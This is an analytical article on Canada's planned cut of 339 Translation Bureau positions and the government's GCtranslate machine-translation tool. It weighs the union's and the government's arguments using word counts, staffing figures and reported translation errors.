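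Demand fell faster than the Bureau expected. *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau*, a Canadian Press story on ElliotLakeToday from March 2025, reports that the Bureau's plan forecast a 9.38% drop in the number of words in 2024–25 and another 2.36% drop in 2025–26, partly because of an election and higher rates. The number of words for departments fell by 20% in 2025–26. GCtranslate arrived that year and probably explains some of the difference, although departments were also under pressure to spend less.

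The Bureau lost 97 employees in the year to March 2026, including 47 translators. If those departures count towards the 339 and translators make up the same share of the rest, about 565 translators will remain in 2030. That is still far more than the 17 needed to revise 5% of the current output, but the 565 would also have to do the rest of the Bureau's work.

Mario Morneau, a PSPC spokesperson, told Morrison that the reduction would affect administrative and management positions as well as translators, and that the final number could change with demand. He said the Bureau would keep enough staff to provide high-quality translation and would continue to use private suppliers. In its plan, the Bureau also promises to keep key and specialized positions filled.

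These assurances are reasonable, but attrition is a poor way to choose who leaves. Retiring translators are experienced and tend to be the best revisers, and the Bureau can't replace them quickly if demand for revision grows. It also had only about half as many student translators in 2025–26 as in the year before. In 2016, CAPE told a parliamentary committee that the Bureau had not hired since 2011 and had lost about a third of its translators, according to Slator, a news site about the language industry.

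If the Bureau charges departments for revision, some will be tempted to skip it because they already have the machine translation. If it revises for free, it takes on work that brings in no income while its revenue is falling. The government could avoid both problems by paying directly for the revision of high-impact texts, as it does for Parliament's translations.

### The union's case

CAPE represents about 800 federal translators, interpreters and terminologists, according to Vachon. The union argues that fewer people will have to work faster, quality will fall, and French speakers will suffer most. In CAPE's *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025), union president Nathan Prier called the plan a betrayal of the Bureau's role under the Official Languages Act. The union wants the government to reverse the plan and fund the Bureau properly.

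Hersberger told Capital Current that someone could miss out on a tax credit because AI translated the explanation badly and no human was involved. This would be a serious harm, but the example is hypothetical. The rules already require a translator to review such a text, so a case like this would mean that a department had broken the rules and wouldn't show that they were too weak.

The union's strongest point is about French. GCtranslate translates into French about 70% of the time, and the Bureau's own services do so even more often. If GCtranslate's errors are equally common in both directions, more than twice as many will end up in French texts as in English ones.

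The claim about workload is harder to check because the published data don't separate employees' work from outside suppliers' work. In May 2025, Hersberger said that translators were handling higher volumes because the Bureau was sending less work to freelancers. The total number of words per translator, including outsourced work, fell by 17% the following year, from about 445,000 to 370,000. But the load on the Bureau's own staff could still have increased. If outside suppliers did 45% of the work in 2024–25, as they had around 2022, this would have happened if their share then dropped below 34%. The Bureau could settle the question by publishing the number of words its employees translate and revise.

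The deadlines that Hersberger complained about in December 2026 would strain the Bureau. To deliver 300,000 words in three days, it would need about 60 people to translate from scratch or 20 to revise a machine draft, at the assumed rates. It could do this occasionally by taking people off other jobs. If such requests are common, some text may well go out with little or no revision. The union has not published counts of these requests or of unrevised texts.

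CAPE would benefit from more hiring, but its members see the machine drafts every day. It could make its case much stronger by publishing anonymized examples of bad translations that reached readers.

Nearly 70 academics also opposed the cuts in an open letter, according to CAPE. In *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines* (2025), university translation professors called AI very useful but warned of hallucinations that are hard to detect, French that sounds like English, and weaker results in specialized fields. Their judgments are informed, but they also have an interest in preserving jobs for their graduates.

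On 20 October 2026, CAPE held a joint press conference on Parliament Hill with two larger unions, the Public Service Alliance of Canada and the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada. Yves Perron and Mario Beaulieu of the Bloc Québécois, a party that defends Quebec's interests and the French language, joined them, as did Don Davies, the New Democratic Party's labour critic. Rebei (2026) reported in *« Le français en paye le prix »* that the unions rarely appear together and that this press conference came just before collective bargaining. The unions therefore had a good reason to show strength that week, regardless of GCtranslate's quality.

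The opposition parties could also accuse the government of inconsistency. Prime Minister Mark Carney had cited protections for language and culture when he suspended trade talks with the United States in August. In September, Perron told the House of Commons that the government couldn't use French as a shield against Donald Trump and then treat it as an unnecessary expense. The charge is effective, but it has little bearing on how many translators the government needs.

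Lévesque (2026) reported in *Intelligence artificielle au fédéral* that a large union of federal professionals and scientists had also urged caution about AI on 7 December, the day of Vachon's article about CAPE. The union warned that AI in general could worsen existing inequalities and threaten women's jobs in particular. Better revision would not resolve these concerns, which are broader than translation quality.

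### The government's case

The government argues that GCtranslate handles routine text, much of which never reached the Bureau, and frees translators for complex work. In its June 2026 news release, it described the tool as a complement to the Bureau's expertise and promised "better value for Canadians".

The word counts support the first part of this argument. The Bureau translated 118 million fewer words in 2025–26 than in 2023–24. Even if all of that work had moved to GCtranslate, it would account for less than a third of the 380 million words the tool translated in its first 13 months. The rest must have come from other sources, such as free websites, departments' own tools, private firms or texts that previously went untranslated. Employees may also run the same text through the tool several times as they edit it, which would inflate the total.

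French-speaking employees benefit when a colleague's email that once would have come only in English now may come in French too. A French version that reverses an instruction could be worse than no translation, but most emails don't contain instructions that could hurt anyone.

There is less evidence that translators now spend more of their time on difficult texts. The Bureau has not published a breakdown of its work by difficulty. The fall in departmental orders suggests that it receives less easy work, but it may be receiving fewer difficult texts as well. Jamie McLennan, president of Manitoba's association of translators, terminologists and interpreters, accepts that AI has a place in translation. But he told Semah that translators spend their time cleaning up after it, and asked whether they wanted their profession to become one of correction. If this is also true at the Bureau, some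 of its translators now do routine correction instead of routine translation.

Public Services and Procurement Canada says in its plan for 2026–27 that the tool will save time and money. It clearly saves time for employees who used to wait two days for a memo, but the money saved is harder to estimate. Revenue of the Bureau's revolving fund fell by $25.1 million in 2025–26, but most of that revenue comes from other parts of the government. Taxpayers save only when total spending falls. The fund's spending fell by $16.8 million, partly because the Bureau also provided fewer hours of interpretation to departments. Any estimate of savings would also have to subtract the cost of building and running GCtranslate and of the time employees spend checking its output.

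The government has its own interest in the answer, because a finding that GCtranslate needs many more revisers would be awkward for two of its policies. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. Officials also have the information that could prove them right, including usage by type of document and translators' assessments, but have published little of it.

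Two people with less at stake than either side agree that the output needs review. Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, told Morrison that AI can help with translation when an institution uses it properly, but that a qualified professional must be involved to avoid errors. She said she would keep monitoring the cuts. Elizabeth Marshman, a translation scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Capital Current that capable people should review important public documents. She did not expect human translators to disappear soon, and said that translating many pages doesn't guarantee effective communication.

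### Do the reported errors support either side?

Radio-Canada also reported problems with the tool. Semah mentions GCtranslate's "recent shortcomings" and links to a Radio-Canada report whose web address refers to AI errors at the Translation Bureau. That report may well be the source of MobileSyrup's story.

To know what the errors mean for staffing, we would need to know how the same kind of text was translated before, if it was. Suppose GCtranslate gets a date wrong in a meeting's minutes. If the team used to write its minutes only in English, its French-speaking members have gained a mostly accurate version with one mistake. If an employee used to paste the minutes into a free website, we would need to know whether that site would have made the same mistake. If a translator used to translate them, the team has probably lost some quality but gained speed.

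The word counts suggest that most of GCtranslate's text did not come from the Bureau, so most of its errors are probably there too. This favours the government only on the number of errors. A single mistake in a public safety warning can do more harm than a thousand in Teams messages, and translators used to handle that sort of text.

It also matters whether the errors were in raw output or in texts that people had already sent or published. Errors in raw output show that somebody needs to check it, which both sides accept. Errors in published texts would contradict the budget's assurance about human revision, or show that the revision had failed. More translators would help if no professional had seen the text, or if one had seen it but had too little time, but not if the department had never asked for a professional check.

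The reported errors therefore don't show whether the Bureau can safely lose the 339 positions. The capacity figures suggest that it has enough translators to revise the high-impact texts at mid-2026 volumes, but that it could need several times as many revisers once the whole public service has the tool. The Bureau will not know how many until the roll-out is complete, and by then some of the people it needs may have retired. It would be safer to slow the reduction until the Bureau has measured how much high-impact text goes through GCtranslate and how many errors its revisers find.
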